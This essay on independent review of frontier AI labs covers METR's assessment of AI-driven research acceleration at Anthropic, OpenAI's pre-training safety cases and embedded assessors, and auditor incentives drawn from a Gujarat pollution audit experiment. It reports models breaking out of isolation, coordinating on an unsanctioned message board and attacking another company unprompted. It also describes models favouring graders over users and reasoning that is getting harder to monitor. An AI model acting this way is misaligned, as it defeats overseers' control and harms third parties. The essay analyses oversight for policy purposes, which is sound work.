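METR's November review came out of its largest study of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six person-months, compared with four for the review of DeepMind's safety case. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

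The study was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this, which the forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR saw a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been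 more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers a clear answer where the private version gave a close and uncertain one. The clear answer was also the more convenient one for Anthropic, which had set the threshold itself and updated it since the previous report. None of this proves that anyone chose the wording to avoid the threshold. Only a reviewer with the private text could detect this kind of framing, and METR did not correct the impression until November, about 12 weeks after publication.

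METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should lie well short of the danger, so that a company has time to strengthen its precautions. In February Anthropic had accepted that if it became less sure that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore affect what the company must report, even if the immediate risk is low.

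For October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this on well-specified tasks and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

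Two further adjustments make it harder to compare this with the threshold. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and only AI's share of the increase counts, the relevant figure is 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, which is below the threshold. But researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so progress without any AI help would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true multiple would be higher. Given this uncertainty, "plausible" is a fair description of the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing after she read the finished study that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

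### What the public could not see

The published data allow a wide range, so much depends on METR's other evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

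This is a serious reason and not only a commercial one, because if AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, publishing instructions for going faster would make the danger worse. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, a reader might have assumed that the test scores were the whole case.

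But the redactions still weaken the challenge. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. Another expert might draw a more or less favourable conclusion from the same evidence, but cannot see it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In March, by contrast, the redacted passages had hardly affected its conclusions. The same was generally true of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it had studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Redactions became a bigger problem as METR moved from criticising a finished document to making its own estimate from internal data, because that data was most worth protecting.

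Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and it also had some control over the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

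Someone outside Anthropic would have to see the redacted material to determine whether the redactions went too far. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

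## OpenAI's safety cases and its embedded assessors

METR's reviews of Anthropic covered models that the company had already trained and, in several cases, released. OpenAI now wants a safety argument before a training run starts or continues. It adopted this policy after models it was still testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

### The break-in and the pauses

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (copies of a model working by themselves) had communicated on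 an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Independent researchers also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

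OpenAI has since paused training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

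A safety case written for release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies scheming, makes this argument about outside testing. Until recently, such testing often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before launch, but Apollo points out that the trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated two months before the break-in, had a similar gap. It applied its risk assessments to models released outside the company, but only "in some cases" to models used inside it.

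### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI published guidelines for frontier training on 28 September, during the second pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that the company should require "structured safety documentation" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI companies can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of ability. The documentation may therefore fall well short of a safety case, and OpenAI will judge how far short is acceptable.

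A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The document must cover three kinds of protection. First, staff should check the training data and the software that scores the model's work, repair exercises that a model can win by cheating, and watch for models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Second, they should secure the isolated environment where the model runs, attack it regularly to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. Third, they should monitor the model during training and set a deadline for acknowledging urgent alerts. If nobody meets the deadline, the run should pause automatically.

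The training team has to defend the case, and the senior managers in charge of the run are directly responsible for it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team must answer the report. Finally, the case goes to a group of senior managers that includes the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.

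On paper, this is better than any review the Nimrod's safety case went through. The dissent report combines a short counter-case with an independent estimate, and somebody has to reply to it, whereas BAE listed its open hazards in a report that nobody read. The work also happens before the company has spent most of the money, which partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases come too late. Staff must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if they discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The FAA had no such rule when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

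The individual vetoes could make a large difference, but only if the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would pass 95% of safe runs and 50% of unsafe ones. If their judgements are independent, all three will pass about 86% of safe runs but only 12.5% of unsafe ones. Unanimous approval is then much better evidence of safety than one reviewer's approval. If all three rely on the same briefing and make the same mistakes, half the unsafe runs will still pass.

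They also have different incentives. According to another Chinese report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), the managers accountable for a run include the head of research and research vice-presidents. One of the reviewers is drawn from these same posts, so a manager could review a safety case for which he is responsible. OpenAI wants to count that responsibility in his performance review. This resembles Flyvbjerg's suggestion that promoters should pay part of an overrun, but the effect will depend on how much weight the performance review gives to safety compared with finishing the model on time.

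卜 also leaves open whether the colleague who writes the dissent report comes from the training team or from another one, a difference that the car safety standard ISO 26262 treats as important. Either way, the colleague works for OpenAI and may have to criticise people who can affect his career.

### Whether staff will dissent

Around the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the break-in. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

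The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press and said that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. Wang said she had opened an executive's sensitive email by accident, through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. Outsiders cannot settle who is right. The three also wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and that nobody knows what contact with outside experts the company allows, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, unclear rules would discourage employees from writing a blunt dissent report or talking freely to an outside assessor.

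David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that the company improves its safeguards by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's criticism does apply to how OpenAI came to write the September guidelines. It applies less to the guidelines themselves than to earlier practice, because a safety case written before a run is an attempt to find problems without waiting for a failure.

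### From research to staff use to release

On 18 November OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage, much like the gateway reviews of public projects. During research, models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around them. Before and during staff use, the company tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by customers.

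One of the controls is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Because the figure is precise, a reviewer can test it, preferably in an unannounced drill. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so the reviewer would also need to know how long people take to notice a problem and decide to act.

Who decides on staff use and release is less clear than who decides on training. The reviewers with individual vetoes may also have a say over these later stages, but OpenAI's older policy, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, divides the power differently. Under that policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a release needs. The group cannot stop a release by itself, because OpenAI's top management can accept or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security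 Committee oversees management's decision.

The board committee is the only one of these bodies outside management. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is stronger than a gateway reviewer's, but the committee can use it well only if somebody tells it what is wrong. The FAA, for example, had the power to refuse approval, but Boeing employees withheld the pilot's ten-second reaction time from it.

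OpenAI has also left the standard for approval vague. The *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and applies the same test during development to models at the "Critical" level. It leaves decision-makers to judge what counts as sufficient. Because no standard is agreed beforehand, two reviewers could accept the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without breaking any rule. It is also unclear who writes the case for staff use or release, and whether a dissent report must accompany it.

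### Four outside assessors

OpenAI has invited outsiders to check this work. On 22 September it published priorities for outside assessment, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence. Each claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case would have saved weeks if DeepMind had followed that rule.

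OpenAI's first priority is for assessors to examine the safety cases, checking whether the evidence is sound, whether the training team kept to the conditions in its case, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. Assessors should also give the developer time to fix problems before publishing their findings. This is clearly right for a security flaw that a criminal could use. For other faults, the public could see only the corrected version unless the assessor also describes the original, as METR did with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

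The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks, which differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
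| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests, transcripts, several models and safety-case documents |

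METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the selected run and the access that OpenAI grants. This freedom is valuable because METR can look for failures that the company's tests missed. METR has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a weaker example of independent challenge. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but its main purpose is to help the developer, so it should not count as a fourth independent opinion on OpenAI's safety cases.

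### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the conditions of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks, including Christmas and New Year. The conditions give them access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought, which outsiders rarely see. They can also examine safety-case documents, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs, and may use some of their own tests.

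Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There are good reasons for all three checks, but a company could also use its right of approval to keep out a persistent critic.

Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal therefore has a downside for OpenAI, because readers will know which part of the evidence is missing.

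Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say so if these restrictions meaningfully affect the conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models.

The second restriction is more serious because OpenAI adopted safety cases in response to what its models did before release. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its overseers and that OpenAI's tests missed it, Transluce will have to leave this out of its public report. In its account of the terms, Transluce does not say whether it could publish the finding once OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may reasonably want to keep unreleased models secret from competitors, but a short statement that its tests missed a serious problem would reveal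 very little about how it built the model.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report. This is the most useful of the terms because it gives the people who can delay a release an account that management has not edited, though the public will still have to trust the committee to act on it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary.

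Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, about four times the effort METR put into its largest study of Anthropic. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what the training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

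Apollo also needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or separate evidence before it can publish something it learned from talking to employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against one person's mistake or faulty memory, but it makes an accurate and embarrassing remark much harder to publish.

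### "Employee-like" access

On 12 September, after Anthropic announced that it would embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to this. METR's team at Anthropic has access closer to what Altman pledged.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that none of them can read employees' Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak and colleagues had warned in their letter that OpenAI might use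 their dismissal to justify giving outsiders "much more limited access and scope".

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its main safety claims. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but it is a weaker reason for falling short of a promise Altman made only two months earlier, when there were no standards either.

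Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he concluded that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

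How much the limits matter depends on the claim under review. To check whether training rewards deception, Apollo mainly needs the training data and saved versions of the model, and it is due to get a selection of both. To check whether a team kept to the conditions in its safety case, Apollo would learn more from ordinary messages and unplanned conversations. The New York Times's story about the ignored warnings depended on emails between employees and executives. British gateway reviewers promise not to attribute what people tell them, but an OpenAI employee who needs the company's approval before speaking cannot expect the same protection.

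Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had identified two other risks before the agreements, that assessors would have too few resources and that their findings would carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI could solve the first by extending the pilots. The second is harder to solve because none of the terms Transluce and Apollo have described lets an assessor stop a training run or a release.

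### Four claims and the evidence so far

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to defeat its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. The claims closely follow a list in Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), where Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence before it can safely continue.

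1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI's assessor largely chose the claims, whereas DeepMind itself chose the claim that its reviewers had to examine. This leaves OpenAI less room to pick convenient claims, but the definitions still matter. In July OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to contain them, which looks like a failure of the second claim, although the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models were taking part in a test, so if "internal use" excludes tests, the third claim could be literally true of models that had broken into another company.

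There is already some unfavourable evidence on the other two. Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour whatever pleases the grader over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This shows that training can teach a model to put its score ahead of the people it works for, although that isn't subversion. On the fourth claim, Korbak and colleagues write that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and that Korbak had been investigating a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. They quote Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist and one of the post-holders who can veto training runs, saying publicly that the ability to monitor reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

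Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four months run until about March. OpenAI ended its second training pause on 1 October, so both organisations will be assessing models while the company builds their successors. METR's first task concerns a run that OpenAI had already started or finished when it made the agreement. For now, the only challenge that OpenAI has promised before a training run goes ahead is the dissent report, which an employee writes.

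## Who picks and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside assessors and decide what they may see. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, but most of the laws and bills on AI auditing would let developers pay their reviewers. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were also chosen and paid by the plants they audited. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a randomised experiment that changed this arrangement for half of the participating plants.

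### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards much like those in today's AI bills. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggested that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the figures.

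The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random to follow new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
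3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. When the engineering colleges checked, they found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell there.

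The next table combines all the air and water pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an excessive reading passed | 65% | 14% |
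| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. The third row gives b, the chance that an unsafe system gets a favourable safety case, which appears in the earlier formula for what such a case is worth. Few other studies of auditing have measured b in the field.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. A developer or government that replaces a lenient reviewer but keeps the same terms may find the next one just as lenient.

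Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty comparison plants also raised the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

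The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened closure over a small breach, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up only where a truthful report was likely to lead to a penalty. An honest review of an AI system may likewise change little if nobody acts on a bad result.

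The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But all the auditors at those plants became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depends on the others. An auditor whose work was not checked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Even if his work was checked, a reputation for leniency would still help him get hired if plants chose their own auditors.

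Gujarat extended the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants again pay for their own audits, but at a fixed fee, which suggests that who pays may matter less than whether the plant can choose the auditor or negotiate the price. J-PAL, the research centre the four economists belong to, does not report how accurate audits have been since then.

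AI reviews are harder to check than pollution audits, because an engineer can measure smoke again ten days later but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. A second reviewer could still repeat parts of an AI review, such as a test or the count of answers in a staff survey. AI also has far fewer qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and random assignment achieves much less with only three or four candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as reviewers probably would at a large AI company.

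### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside tests before a release. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories must appoint qualified independent evaluators of their own choosing and give them adequate access, information and time.

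A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer makes this comparison itself, much as Google relied on its own judgement when it reused test results for later versions of Gemini. A developer can also skip the evaluation if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

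Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The AI Act itself is stronger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and can require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require outside review. A large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, and it could lawfully report that none were. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law gives nobody the power to block a release.

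*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the idea behind SB 53. Companies understand the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify what they say. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state will depend mostly on documents that developers write about themselves.

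New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

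The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no means of enforcement, and describes its assessment requirements as broad. The administration had also finished a separate voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but reportedly declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

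Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to each hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will start before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Starting early would be useful if the auditors could criticise the drafts, but they could also end up confirming that a company meets a low standard it set for itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

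### The bills before Congress

The main bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Democratic support. Under one of its two levels of outside review, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, because the audit doesn't assess the framework itself.

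The second level applies to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They would also need an assessment by an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a higher risk by forecasting larger benefits. Promoters often overestimate benefits, as Flyvbjerg found with urban rail.

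The rules on losing a licence are more promising. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put objections in writing, but it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The department would also set criteria for deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new risk assessment. Boeing had far more freedom to decide this for itself when it made MCAS more powerful.

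Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, provided it "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would prevent the crudest corruption, but it would do little about the pressure on evaluators to win repeat business, because a developer could pay the full fee for a critical report and hire somebody else the following year.

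Under the draft, evaluators who find an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a ten-week assessment could therefore wait more than nine weeks to report it.

Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In a safety case, the burden of proof falls on the developer, but this rule would shift it to the government. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, for example, found that its argument did not justify its main claim. They did not find that a disaster was imminent, so their findings alone would not have been grounds for blocking the model.

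*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic’s draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

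| Rule or proposal | Who picks and pays | What a bad finding can lead to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model under the AI Act | In force for companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses a reviewer | A fine if the developer broke its own framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses a reviewer | A fine | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
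| White House accord | The developer | A report to a board committee | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The verifier prescribes remedies and reports to the Commerce Department | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer may pay a registered evaluator | The government can block the model if catastrophe is imminent | Draft, awaiting revision |

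None of these assigns reviewers the way Gujarat did. Norway also limits ministries' choice of reviewer by making them use consultancies from a pool that its finance ministry selects.

### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea behind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers under the name "regulatory markets". The government sets a level of safety and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these organisations, and the government can punish an organisation whose clients fall short.

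The best argument for this design is that governments understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it and write rules that quickly go out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists, devise new tests and compete to find better methods. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers and that Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have given developers who met a private body's standards protection from some lawsuits, but it failed this year.

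The essay's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, who could then compete by being lenient. Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there already needed a licence under the old rules and could lose it for false reports, but this threat failed because almost nobody checked the reports.

Suppose a verifier that writes a tough report has a 30% chance of losing a $10 million contract, an expected loss of $3 million. If it is caught writing a lenient report, it loses a licence worth $100 million. If only a disaster can expose the leniency, and the chance of that is 1%, a lenient report has an expected cost of $1 million and is the more profitable choice. If the government also re-examines one report in five and detects leniency half the time, that expected cost rises to about $11 million, and an honest report becomes more profitable. The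 licensing scheme therefore depends on a government that can recognise a bad review, although the argument for private verifiers starts from the premise that the government lacks expertise. The government would still need fewer experts to re-examine a sample of reports than to review every safety case itself.

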